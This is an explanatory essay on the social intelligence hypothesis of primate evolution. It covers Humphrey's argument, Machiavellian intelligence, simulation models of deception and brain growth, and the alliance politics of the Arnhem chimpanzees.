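# The social intelligence hypothesis: whether primate minds evolved for deception and alliances, and what that implies for AI

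## What does the social intelligence hypothesis claim?

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that the demands of living in social groups were a main cause of the evolution of intelligence in primates, especially humans. A monkey or ape that spends years among the same companions competes with them for food and mates, but also relies on them for help. Some individuals manage these relationships better than others. If they leave more offspring as a result, and the offspring inherit the skill, the species will become more skilful over many generations. Zuberbühler and Byrne give roughly this reasoning in *Social cognition*. Biologists call any feature of an animal's surroundings that works in this way a selection pressure. Cold, for example, is a selection pressure for thick fur, and according to the hypothesis, the other members of a group are a selection pressure for intelligence.

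Until the 1980s, most researchers thought intelligence evolved to deal with the physical environment, as the primatologist Richard Byrne recalled in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018). Animals needed it to find food and get at it, remember safe places, and notice signs of danger. For human evolution, this view had a slogan dating from 1949, "Man the tool maker". Complex societies were thought to be a by-product of technical intelligence. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of social life came first and drove the evolution of intelligence.

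### Humphrey's puzzle

The best-known argument for the reversal comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose paper *The social function of intellect* (1976) opens with a story about Henry Ford. Ford supposedly sent inspectors round American scrap yards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of use left, so Ford ordered that future ones be made worse. Humphrey expects natural selection to limit excess at least as strictly, so an animal should not have abilities far beyond what its life requires.

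Apes look like an exception. They solve laboratory problems that require real reasoning, yet Humphrey had never heard of a wild chimpanzee fully using that capacity on a practical problem that mattered to its survival. After two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, he thought they led the simplest life of any animal in the forest. Food was plentiful and easy to harvest, predators were few if any, and the gorillas did little except eat, sleep and play. This raises the question of what their intelligence is for.

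The answer depends on what counts as intelligence. Humphrey wanted a definition that did not assume intelligence is useful, so he called an animal intelligent when it modifies its behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence. In low-level intelligence, the animal infers that something will happen because it has happened before in similar circumstances. In high-level intelligence, which Humphrey calls creative, the animal infers that something will happen because a new combination of events entails it. Low-level intelligence is common among animals, so the puzzle concerns the creative kind.

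Humphrey doubted that chimpanzees' technology was a product of creative intelligence. His main example is termite fishing, in which a chimpanzee pushes a probe into a termite mound and draws out the insects that cling to it. The researcher Geza Teleki tried it and concluded that nobody could work out in advance which probe to choose, where to insert it or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying an old and experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. Such learning needs only low-level intelligence. Humphrey also suggested that a good stock of techniques can take the place of intelligence, because nobody needs to invent a technique that the young can pick up by simple association.

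Humphrey accepted that inventiveness is sometimes useful, but he asked how clever an animal must be before more cleverness stops helping it. Even Einstein, he remarked, could not score above 100% in a school exam. Field observers may miss an animal's clever moments, just as an ethologist watching Einstein through field glasses might have concluded that he had a humdrum mind. Humphrey accepted this comparison but thought it supported his own point, because Einstein too showed his genius at rare times in artificial situations and did not need it for ordinary practical affairs.

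Humphrey's premise about thrift seems sound. Brain tissue needs a constant supply of energy, and Byrne points out that a larger brain therefore puts an animal at greater risk, so it must bring some benefit in return. The premise that practical life is easy is weaker, because it rests largely on a lack of reports to the contrary, and later work has made feeding look more demanding for apes than Humphrey supposed. Byrne describes great apes learning to prepare food in many steps, with smaller routines inside larger ones and different tasks for each hand and even for separate fingers. In his view, technical skill distinguishes apes from monkeys better than group size does. Humphrey gave a good reason to look for a use of intelligence that field observers had overlooked, but he did not show that practical life was too easy to be part of the explanation.

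### Crusoe, Friday and the game of chess

Humphrey's own solution is that apes may have little use for invention, but they cannot live without wide factual knowledge of their habitat and of the techniques for exploiting it. They can acquire that knowledge only in a community. The group works as a kind of "polytechnic school" that shelters the young while they experiment and gives them older animals to copy. Where this schooling improves survival, selection will lengthen childhood and keep the old in the group for longer.

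The school also creates conflict, because it brings together infants, parents, cousins and grandparents, some of whom need tolerance and a share of the food, while food and mates are sometimes scarce. Different individuals have an interest in starting, joining or stopping the quarrels that follow. Each member benefits if the group holds together but also gains by outmanoeuvring the others in it. Humphrey thinks creative intelligence evolved to balance these interests, and he proposes that its chief role is "to hold society together". He adds that competition among clever companions would then keep raising the level of intelligence needed.

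Humphrey illustrates the hypothesis with Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Crusoe faces hunger, weather and danger, the kinds of problems that, on the older view, made primates clever. Humphrey thinks that Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived, and that it would have been harder still with a Monday, a Tuesday, a Wednesday and a Thursday there too. Unlike a shelter, Friday might change what he does in response to Crusoe's plans.

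Humphrey compares social life with chess because a monkey that wants to change another's behaviour is dealing with an animal that reacts, and that may have aims of its own. Each move allows several replies, and each reply allows several further moves, so the player has to look ahead along the branches of a tree of possibilities. A footnote, drawing on a report of the first World Computer Chess Championship, adds that weak players look a short way down many branches, whereas strong players discard most branches early and look deep into a few. Humphrey suspects that social skill might likewise involve learning standard openings and defences, which quickly get an encounter to the point where a decision matters. But accumulated knowledge alone will not win the social game, because the evidence is ambiguous and short-lived, and it changes partly in response to what the player does.

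Humphrey recognized that the comparison with chess fails because a chess player wants only to win. Social animals usually temper their selfishness with what he calls sympathy, a tendency to identify with a partner and to adopt the partner's goals to some extent. The hypothesis therefore included cooperation as well as competition from the start.

Humphrey says the idea came to him while he was looking at caged monkeys. His own laboratory monkeys lived alone, while those of his Cambridge colleague Robert Hinde lived in groups of eight or nine, in larger cages with almost nothing in them. Humphrey at first worried about what such bare surroundings would do to their minds. Then he noticed an infant pestering its mother, two adolescents in a mock fight, and a female trying to sidle up to a male who was grooming another monkey, and he realized that the monkeys had each other to explore.

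Humphrey argued that social life takes time away from productive work. An animal that spends the whole morning socialising must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. Wild chimpanzees become much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and Humphrey guessed that they don't have enough time to socialise. He therefore expected complex societies to appear only where better technique greatly increases the return on work. Later summaries often omit this qualification, which gives ecology a role in Humphrey's account too, because the environment determines whether a species has time for the kind of society that makes intelligence useful.

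### From baboons to Machiavelli

Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead, struck by how male baboons manoeuvred around each other, proposed that coping with companions could make a species cleverer overall. Alison Jolly's paper on lemurs followed in 1966. Humphrey learned of it only after writing his own, and added a postscript acknowledging that it had anticipated several of his points.

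Jolly's case rests on evidence, whereas Humphrey's is mostly an argument from elimination. The lemurs she watched were highly social but seemed inept with objects. If complex societies were a product of technical intelligence, animals like these should not exist. Jolly suggested instead that social life came first and might have produced general intelligence. Later testing partly supports her contrast between lemurs' social and technical abilities. *The lemur baseline* tested lemurs on a set of tasks designed for comparing primates. Species differed less on the social tasks than on the others, and lemurs did as well as monkeys on tasks about what others see or intend. But Jolly's lemurs also pose a problem for her own view, because they lived socially without showing much sign of general intelligence. Social life alone therefore cannot be sufficient to produce it.

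The name "Machiavellian intelligence" goes back to de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics*, which appeared in English in 1982. The book described power struggles among the male chimpanzees of Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands and quoted Niccolò Machiavelli to explain the logic of their alliances. On a page hosted by Emory University, de Waal recalls that he felt he was risking his career, because he had been trained to avoid any talk of intentions or emotions in animals.

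Byrne and his colleague Andrew Whiten adopted the adjective "Machiavellian" for *Machiavellian Intelligence*, the 1988 book that reprinted the papers by Chance and Mead, Jolly, and Humphrey alongside new studies of alliances, deception and social knowledge. The book made the idea famous. Its opening chapter used the plural in its title, *The Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses* (1988), and Whiten and Byrne (1997) admitted in *Machiavellian intelligence* that the 1988 volume did not contain a single clear definition of the hypothesis. They preferred to call it a "banner for a cluster of hypotheses", and conceded that vagueness might have helped its popularity.

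The social brain hypothesis, associated above all with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, followed in the 1990s. Dunbar's version uses brain measurements, particularly the size of the neocortex, in place of direct measurements of intelligence. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It is heavily involved in perception, planning and the control of action, and it has expanded more than other regions in primates. If social life demands brainpower, species that live in larger groups should tend to have a larger neocortex. The emphasis of this work has shifted. *Evolution of the social brain*, a 1997 chapter by Barton and Dunbar, describes a spiralling arms race between social competitors. Dunbar's more recent *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates* focuses on the stress of group life, and treats large brains as a requirement for the demanding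 ways in which primates defuse it.

### What "Machiavellian" covers

Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, call it a common misconception that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is about cheating and bullying. They attribute the misconception to the fame of Byrne and Whiten's early work on deception in baboons and to personality psychology's use of a similar word. Byrne and Whiten are partly responsible, since in the 1988 book they described deception as "a particularly sensitive yardstick" for the depth of a species' Machiavellian intelligence.

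Byrne's own account is much broader. He counts friendship, reconciliation, support for kin and the exchange of favours as Machiavellian intelligence just as much as deception, because the ultimate benefit goes to the actor or its relatives, whether the act is kind or unkind. Machiavelli likewise advised a prince to be friendly, generous and cooperative for as long as it benefited him. Old World monkeys, for example, groom unrelated companions who later help them in fights. When a fight disrupts an important friendship, one of the two soon makes a friendly approach, which usually repairs it.

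Some of this behaviour is unkind but not deceitful. Hopper and colleagues describe a study at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Zambia, where researchers installed a juice fountain three metres from the buttons that worked it, so that no chimpanzee could press and drink at the same time. A 24-year-old male called Bobby repeatedly coerced two youngsters, aged six and four, into pressing the buttons while he drank.

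Machiavellian intelligence is different from Machiavellianism, the human personality trait, which refers to an ability to detach oneself from ordinary morality and emotion in order to deceive and manipulate people better. A person can score low on that trait and still have plenty of Machiavellian intelligence in Byrne's sense. De Waal was uneasy with the label "Machiavellian" for much the same reason. In a note quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, he observed that a male waiting for the right moment to make peace with a rival is hardly Machiavellian as most people use the word. Some researchers now say "social intelligence" instead, but Byrne thinks that term makes it easy to forget that the benefits are selfish.

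### Three claims under one name

People who accept the hypothesis may be accepting different things, which is a larger source of confusion. According to Hopper and colleagues, Whiten and Byrne found three claims in Humphrey's essay. Different observations would count against each claim.

The most modest claim is that animals with complex social lives have mental adaptations for coping with them. Byrne says a primate must at least recognise its companions as individuals and remember their ranks, their past associations and who has helped whom. This claim would be hard to defend if group-living monkeys treated their companions as interchangeable, or if they kept track of them no better than comparable solitary species could. Field studies have ruled out the first possibility by showing that primates treat one another quite differently depending on kinship, friendship and past dealings.

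The modest claim does not require a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another individual sees, knows, wants or believes. Krupenye and Call (2020) trace the term to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. An animal without one might still learn that stealing food succeeds when a rival's back is turned, but it would not understand that the rival cannot see. Byrne argues that a good memory, sharp perception and fast learning can support most of the social complexity observed in animals, so a species could be socially skilled in many ways without understanding that others have minds.

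The bolder, general version of the hypothesis is that social life selected for intelligence usable in any domain, so an ape whose ancestors needed to handle rivals is also better at handling locks and puzzles. Humphrey and Jolly had this version in mind, and it would explain the laboratory feats. It predicts that more social species will do better on both social and nonsocial tasks, so a consistent advantage on social tasks alone would count against it. It is harder to confirm than to refute. Byrne asks how anyone can tell which part of life drove a general rise in intelligence. Food that was hard to obtain could have produced the same general ability.

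In the special version of the hypothesis, social life selected for better social cognition in particular, and skills such as navigation or foraging need not have improved. If more social species outperformed less social ones equally on social and nonsocial tasks, or had no advantage on social tasks, that would be evidence against this version.

Researchers test either version by measuring sociality and cognitive ability in several species and looking for a correlation. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested ten animals from each of six lemur species, whose typical group sizes range from 3 in the mongoose lemur to 15.6 in the ring-tailed lemur. In the social task, two people each guarded a piece of food, but only one of them could see it. If a lemur went for the food that person was guarding, she snatched it away.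 Overall, the lemurs chose correctly in 67.5% of trials when the person who couldn't see the food had her back turned, but performed at chance when the only clue was whether a headband covered a person's eyes or mouth.

A simple correlation across six species would mislead, because related species resemble each other through common descent. Three of the six belong to the same genus, *Eulemur*. If they inherited both their group size and their skill from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. MacLean and colleagues used a statistical method called phylogenetic correction to account for this. They fitted a line relating score to group size, but instead of assuming that each species departs from the line independently, they expected species that share more ancestry to depart from it in more similar ways. They estimated from the data how strongly shared ancestry counts,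 a quantity called λ. With this correction, each additional group member was associated with a score about 1.65 percentage points higher on the social task (p = 0.03).

Group size did not predict scores on the nonsocial task, which tested inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. Brain size predicted neither score. We would expect this pattern if the special version were true. It is only weak evidence against the general version, because the study covered six species and used a single test of self-control to represent all nonsocial intelligence. When the researchers left out the ring-tailed lemurs, who live in the largest groups and scored best, the link between group size and social scores held only in the condition where one person had turned her back.

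Results from other animals are also inconclusive. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) notes that some comparisons of sociality with cognitive performance have found a link and others have not.

Researchers disagree about whether social life must be the primary cause of every advance in intelligence or only one cause among several. One clear exception would refute the first version of the hypothesis but prove little against the second. Humphrey had already named two difficult cases: wolves, which are highly social but don't seem intelligent enough, and orangutans, which are intelligent but don't seem social enough. Byrne asks what would follow if the fairly solitary orangutan consistently outperformed the baboon, which cannot live outside a group. One researcher could call that a refutation, since both animals are primates, while another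 could reply that it is unfair to compare an ape with a monkey. According to Byrne, different authors have made opposite choices on every question of this kind.

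## How could rivalry and cooperation within a group select for intelligence?

If social life made primates clever, something must have kept selecting for intelligence even after they could tell their companions apart and remember who outranked whom. Humphrey argued that no fixed amount of social skill is enough, because the amount an animal needs depends on how skilful its companions are. Since 2006, researchers have turned versions of this argument into mathematical models and computer simulations, which make it easier to see which assumptions the argument depends on.

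### Humphrey's ratchet

Fishing for termites stays about as hard from one generation of chimpanzees to the next. Once most of them can do it well, extra cleverness brings little extra food. Outwitting a companion, however, gets harder as companions become more skilled. Suppose one female is slightly better than the others at foreseeing who will take whose side in a quarrel, and has more surviving offspring as a result. Some of them inherit her skill and compete with the rest of their generation. After enough generations, her level of skill is average, and an animal needs more skill to gain the same advantage.

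Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and compared it to a "self-winding watch". It depends on the rivals belonging to one breeding population, because the genes that help an animal win today will also be in the animals its descendants have to beat. It also depends on three conditions that Humphrey stated: cleverer animals must do better socially, socially successful animals must leave more offspring, and cleverness must be at least partly heritable. The process does not select for intelligence if males win their rank by size alone, or if rank makes little difference to breeding.

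Humphrey thought selection for greater intelligence could stop if brains reached a physiological limit or if intelligence became a burden. He considered the second more likely, because social arguments would eventually take more time to settle than animals could spare. In most of the later models, the limit comes instead from the resources needed to grow and maintain a large brain.

### Rival males and the tricks they learn

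In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated the ratchet in populations of roughly 50 to 150 animals whose males compete for mates. The males compete using strategies they learn from one another, called memes, a word for any idea or behaviour that spreads by copying. The simulation does not specify what a strategy is, so it could be a bluff or a way of recruiting an ally. Each strategy has only two properties, its usefulness in a contest and its complexity, both numbers between 0 and 1. More useful strategies tend to be more complex, and complex ones are harder to learn.

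Genes control two traits of the brain. Learning ability determines how quickly a male picks up strategies, and cerebral capacity determines how many he can hold. Every animal starts with zero of both. Males occasionally invent a strategy and occasionally forget one, but otherwise they copy. The rate at which a male learns a particular strategy is proportional to

(his learning ability ÷ the strategy's complexity) × the number of copies already in the population,

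and it drops almost to zero once his brain is full. Common strategies therefore spread faster than rare ones, and simple strategies spread faster than complex ones.

When two males meet, the simulation adds up the value of the strategies each of them knows. The chance that a male wins depends on the difference between the two totals, so any strategy that both males know cancels out. This is Humphrey's ratchet in mathematical form, since a strategy gives no advantage once every male has learned it. A male who wins all his contests has, in effect, 5, 10 or 20 times as many females to mate with as a male who wins half of his, depending on the run.

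A better brain reduces an animal's chance of surviving to adulthood. Gavrilets and Vose set this chance at

v = exp{−½[(a/2)² + (k/2)²]},

where a is learning ability and k is cerebral capacity as a fraction of the maximum. With zero of both, survival is certain. With a tenth of the maximum of both, the chance is still 99.75%, but with the full maximum of both it drops to 78%. The first steps towards a bigger brain thus cost almost nothing, and later steps cost much more.

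The simulated populations went through three phases:

- **Dormant phase.** For thousands of generations almost nothing happens. Learning ability is useless to a male with no capacity to store what he learns, capacity is useless to a male who cannot learn, and both are useless when there is nobody to copy. Selection therefore keeps both traits near zero. The phase ends when mutations happen to raise both traits and their carriers survive long enough to learn something. With parameters that Gavrilets and Vose consider realistic, this takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations. The wait is shorter in larger populations and when more genes affect each trait, mainly because both supply more mutations.
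- **Cognitive explosion.** Once some males can learn, the number of strategies, learning ability and capacity all rise together. A larger stock of strategies makes a better brain more valuable, and better brains keep more strategies in circulation. Both traits reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.
- **Saturation phase.** The cost of a large brain eventually cancels the benefit of winning more contests, and growth stops.

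Gavrilets and Vose conclude that significant cognitive abilities can evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, although the longest waits would take the total beyond that. At 20 to 25 years per human generation, that is 200,000 to 500,000 years. The human lineage had longer, so lack of time is not a good objection to the hypothesis. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, put the growth of the brain from about 400–500 to 1,300–1,500 cubic centimetres at roughly two million years.

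The runaway follows from a few assumptions. Contests depend on relative skill, so greater skill is always an advantage. Winners father many more offspring. Strategies spread by copying, so each new one makes the ability to learn more valuable. Strategies never harm the males who use them, and males copy them without error. Gavrilets and Vose expect that harmful strategies would delay the runaway, and that copying errors would slow it unless some errors improved a strategy. They expect it to speed up if males preferred to copy successful males, or if migrants brought new genes from other populations.

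In one set of runs with a maximum capacity of 64, average capacity settled at 57.0 when an unbeaten male could mate with 20 females, but at 47.5 when he could mate with only 5. Gavrilets and Vose infer that cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success no longer brings many more children. Their model allows such a decline because the disadvantages of a large brain remain when its benefit shrinks. Humphrey, by contrast, thought there could be "no going back" once the ratchet was in place.

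It is less clear that the simulated males acquire the creative intelligence that Humphrey wanted to explain. They invent strategies at a constant rate, however good their brains are, so selection cannot favour inventiveness. Their capacity to store copied tricks grows most, and the tricks become simpler over time because simple ones spread faster. The simulation supports Humphrey's ratchet, but only for low-level intelligence, which he did not find puzzling.

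### Would other skills do as well?

Markov and Markov argue that any skill, not just Machiavellian strategies, could cause the explosion if it is useful, demanding for the brain and learned from others. They tested this with a simulation in which animals live in groups, obtain food together and then divide it. The animals can learn selfish tricks, which get an individual a larger share of the group's food, and cooperative hunting skills, which get the group more food but bring no special benefit to the hunter. Parents must spend more resources to raise a child with a larger brain.

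The outcome depended on how strongly groups competed with each other. When the whole population was a single group, selfish tricks led to larger brains, but hunting skills did not, because the animals were already taking all the available food. When groups were limited to 15 members and competed fiercely, hunting skills produced very large brains, and tricks produced less growth than they had in the single group. A culture with both kinds of skill produced substantial brain growth at every level of competition.

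Markov and Markov are right that the skills need not be Machiavellian. But competition seems to matter more than their general argument implies, since in their simulation neither kind of skill did much to increase brain size unless there was a rival to outdo, either a companion or another group. The simulation also produced a version of Humphrey's time limit, in which brains stopped growing partly because animals with very large memories spent too much of their lives filling them.

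The model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) leaves out contests between rivals. Its animals acquire any useful knowledge, including about food and predators, and a more knowledgeable population can grow larger. Under some narrow conditions, brain size and knowledge still increase each other, because each generation adds to what it learned from the last. In *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015), selection comes from joint efforts against nature or against other groups. Gavrilets found that the ability to collaborate is more likely to evolve first through conflict between groups, after which the animals can use it against nature too.

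Rivalry within a group can set off a runaway increase in intelligence, but so can other things. The kind of mind that results depends on the cause, since a brain that evolved for joint hunting need not be especially good at manipulation.

### When deception pays

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to examine how cooperation might itself create an opening for deceit, which none of the models above does. In each round, a player can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give its partner a larger amount b. Both players do well if both help, but each keeps c by not helping.

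The population has three types of players. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help in return. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they hide it, for instance by waiting until nobody is watching, and hiding it lowers their payoff by d.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They help an honest defector in a proportion s of rounds. A deception succeeds with probability q, and when it fails the cooperator may still help by mistake. A deceiver therefore receives help in a proportion e of its rounds with cooperators, where

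e = q + s − qs.

If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population, the average payoffs per round are:

- conditional cooperator: (b − c)x − cey − csz
- tactical deceiver: bex − d
- honest defector: bsx

A cooperator gains from other cooperators and loses something to both kinds of cheat, so its payoff has three parts. A strategy spreads when its payoff is higher than the population average.

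McNally and Jackson illustrate the game with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Suppose deception lowers the deceiver's payoff by d = 0.2. In a population of only cooperators, each earns b − c = 1.0. A single honest defector would earn only 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so honest defectors cannot invade. A single deceiver's payoff depends on q, how often its deception works. If q = 0.8, then e = 0.84, and the deceiver earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.2 = 1.06, more than the cooperators earn. If q = 0.5, then e = 0.6, and the deceiver earns only 0.7. With these numbers, deceivers can invade when q is above 0.75.

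But if q stays at 0.8, deceivers replace the cooperators they exploit, until everyone loses 0.2 by hiding their cheating from partners who never help anyway. An honest defector in that population earns 0 instead of −0.2, so honest defectors take over and cooperation collapses. Deception appears only briefly, so there is no lasting selection for doing it better.

Deceivers can persist if deception works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suggest that this happens because cooperators who often encounter a trick learn to recognise it. In the simplest case, which they use, the probability that deception works is q = 1 − y, where y is the proportion of deceivers. Deception then almost always works when deceivers are rare and almost never works when nearly everyone is a deceiver. A rare deceiver among cooperators now earns b − d = 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the cooperators,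 so deceivers will spread.

We can use the payoff formulas to work out when a rare cooperator can invade a population of deceivers. When y is close to 1, q is close to 0 and e falls to s. The cooperator has no other cooperators to gain from and helps deceivers by mistake in a proportion s of rounds, so its payoff is −cs. The deceivers have almost nobody to exploit, and concealment still lowers their payoff to −d. The cooperator can therefore invade when −cs > −d, or cs < d. McNally and Jackson print the condition as −cs < −d, which appears to be a slip, because the cooperator would then invade exactly when it does worse than the deceivers. In the example, the cooperator's payoff is −0.1 and the deceivers' is −0.2, so the cooperator invades.

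Since each type can invade the other, the population settles at a mixture. With no honest defectors present, y = 1 − x, so q = x and e = 0.2 + 0.8x. The two types do equally well when

x − 0.5(0.2 + 0.8x)(1 − x) = 1.5(0.2 + 0.8x)x − 0.2,

which simplifies to 8x² − 4x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.68, so about 68% of the population are cooperators and 32% are deceivers. Both types earn about 0.56. An honest defector would earn only about 0.20, so it cannot invade.

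Deception spreads because it benefits the individual, even though everyone in this mixture, including the deceivers, earns less than the 1.0 that each would earn in a population of cooperators. If deception reduced a deceiver's earnings by less, with d = 0.1, the mixture would shift to half cooperators and half deceivers.

The game gives a good reason to expect cooperation and deception to evolve together. Conditional cooperators recognise honest defectors and give them little, which makes concealment worth the effort. McNally and Jackson therefore predicted that species with more forms of cooperation should deceive more, and tested this on records of primate behaviour.

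The link to intelligence is weaker because the strategies are fixed and no brain evolves. The cost d could represent the burden of a cleverer brain, but it could equally represent time lost while waiting behind a bush. McNally and Jackson stress that an animal can deceive without any belief about the effect of its actions. Cooperators get better at detecting deception only because the formula for q assumes they do, and the improvement does not lower their payoff. The game therefore does not explain how detection, half of the arms race between deceivers and detectors, evolves.

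### Networks that evolve as they play

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) had already simulated players whose brains do evolve. They gave each of 50 players a small artificial neural network, in which connected nodes add up weighted signals and pass on the result. Two input nodes received the player's own payoff and its opponent's from the previous round, and an output node gave the probability that the player would cooperate in the next one.

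A network could have up to ten nodes for computation between input and output. Each of these could have a partner node that stored its previous state, so the network could build up a memory of earlier rounds. A player with none of these nodes could only always cooperate or always defect. McNally and colleagues used the number of nodes as their measure of intelligence. Like brain size, it measures capacity rather than how wisely an individual uses it.

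Some populations played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and others played a repeated snowdrift game. The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. A player scored the following points in each round.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
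| Player defects, opponent cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, opponent defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

In every generation, each individual played all the others. Its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty of 0.01 per node, and fitter individuals were more likely to reproduce. Mutations altered the connections and occasionally added or removed a node. The penalty was only 0.2 points even for the largest network, which had 20 nodes, while mutual cooperation earned 4 points more than mutual defection in both games. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations. They measured selection for intelligence by calculating, in each generation, how strongly network size was associated with fitness.

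Larger networks had the greatest advantage while cooperation was becoming established. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was when cooperation was rising from zero, and in the snowdrift game, when it was just above 23%, the level expected if players met only once. When almost everyone defects, defecting too takes little brainpower, and when almost everyone cooperates, a player that always cooperates does well without the burden of a large network. Between these extremes, a player benefits from working out whom to cooperate with.

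This advantage did not last. Once cooperation was common, simple players that always cooperated spread, and defectors and "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then stopped, could exploit them. Cooperation fell, and the cycle could start again. McNally and colleagues also found signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more players based their moves on what had happened before. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection was stronger when more players used tit-for-tat (do what the opponent did last) and Pavlov (repeat a move that paid well), two familiar strategies of this kind, but only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. At lower levels of cooperation, these two strategies were associated with slightly weaker selection, and harsher players that responded to their opponents drove the selection for larger networks instead.

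This model is closer to Humphrey's idea than the others are, because clever opponents make cleverness more useful and the strategies are not written in advance. It also supports his view that the problem lies in balancing cooperation and competition, since a large network had little to gain in a population of pure cheats. As average network size rose, cooperation became somewhat rarer in the prisoner's dilemma and hardly changed in the snowdrift game, while its highs and lows became more extreme in both.

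### From a possible cause to an actual one

These models show that the social intelligence hypothesis remains coherent when its details are worked out. Rivals can drive up each other's abilities despite the disadvantages of a large brain, and fast enough to fit human evolution.

It is much harder to show that this is what happened. Gavrilets and Vose say they wanted to explore whether the argument is plausible, and that their model should not be applied directly to human history. The model also does not explain why a cognitive explosion occurred only in the human lineage, when males compete for mates in a great many species. Either most of those species lack something the runaway process needs, such as strategies worth copying, or the model makes the process too easy to start. And since rivalry, joint hunting and accumulated knowledge can all produce large brains in simulations, we cannot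 infer from the size of the human brain alone which of them was responsible.

The models also leave open whether social life selected for general intelligence or only for social skill. The evolving networks play only one game, and the brains in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation hold only strategies for contests. Gavrilets and Vose suggest that a complex brain, once it exists, can also deal with tools, language and the environment, but their simulation does not test this.

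Byrne wrote in 2018 that clear evidence for the hypothesis in real species had been elusive. Lein, Aprili and colleagues (2025), in *The meaning of social complexity*, suggest one reason. They simulated 200 species that were identical except for group size, the number of companions each animal dealt with, and how often it dealt with them. Animals competed for resources by fighting or giving way. They could remember earlier fights, which helped them judge whom to challenge, but a larger memory used more energy. Across all 200, species with larger groups evolved larger memories, as the hypothesis predicts. The link with group size disappeared among the 40 species whose members interacted least often. In another subset of 28 species, animals that interacted more often had smaller memories, because they also had fewer partners. A biologist who studied only those 28 species would have found evidence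 against the hypothesis, even though differences in social life were the only possible cause of differences in memory in the simulation.

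## What do alliances demand of a primate's mind?

In Lein and colleagues' simulation, an animal judged whom to challenge by remembering earlier fights. In a real primate group that may not be enough, because other animals can join in. Two animals that join forces in one conflict form a coalition, and a lasting partnership is an alliance. A weak rival with a strong ally can be more dangerous than a strong rival without one, so an animal needs to know about relationships between others as well as its own.

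### The struggle at Arnhem

The best-known example comes from the chimpanzees of Arnhem Zoo, whose power struggles Frans de Waal described in *Chimpanzee Politics* and later in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (1986). The paper covers six years in the lives of three adult males, Yeroen, Luit and Nikkie, who lived with a fourth male, nine adult females and a growing number of young. De Waal ranked the males by who pant-grunted to whom. A subordinate gives this greeting while lowering its body and looking up at the other animal, and in any pair, only one chimpanzee gives it to the other at a time.

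In the summer of 1976, Luit stopped pant-grunting to Yeroen, the oldest and top-ranking, or "alpha", male. Luit began to challenge him with noisy displays, and all the adult females came to Yeroen's defence. Nikkie, who was much younger, helped Luit against the females but never took on Yeroen directly. After several months Yeroen submitted to Luit, and later to Nikkie as well. Luit's chances had depended not only on whether he could beat Yeroen, but also on who would defend Yeroen and who would keep those defenders busy.

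Luit and Nikkie then competed every day to sit with Yeroen and groom him, and each tried to keep the other away. After about a year, Yeroen sided with Nikkie against Luit. Almost all the females supported Luit by then, but he could not hold out against two adult males, and Nikkie became alpha.

De Waal explains Yeroen's choice with a paradox known as "strength is weakness". The strongest of three rivals tends to provoke the other two into joining forces, because each gains more from the other than from the strongest, who will try to keep everything. Suppose three males have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, any two can defeat the third, and the winners share the benefits in proportion to their strength. The weakest male would get 3/8 of the benefits (38%) by joining the strongest, but 3/7 (43%) by joining the middle one. The middle male would get 4/9 (44%) with the strongest, but 4/7 (57%) with the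 weakest. To choose well, a male has to compare his two rivals with each other, not just with himself. In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, an essay for Scientific American, de Waal adds that the male with the most supporters usually wins, so size and strength are poor guides to rank.

Nikkie now depended on Yeroen, who took advantage of this. When a female was in oestrus (sexually receptive), Yeroen enlisted Luit's help if Nikkie approached her and Nikkie's help if Luit did. In Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either of the others. But this worked only while Luit and Nikkie were willing to act against each other. Late in 1978 both stopped helping Yeroen in these contests, and in Nikkie's second year both mated more often than Yeroen.

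So the same two males could be rivals in one situation and partners in another. In 1979 a student, Fred Ruoff, recorded which of the three males displayed together. Luit and Nikkie accounted for 14% of the 111 joint displays when no female was in oestrus, and 30% of the 107 when at least one was.

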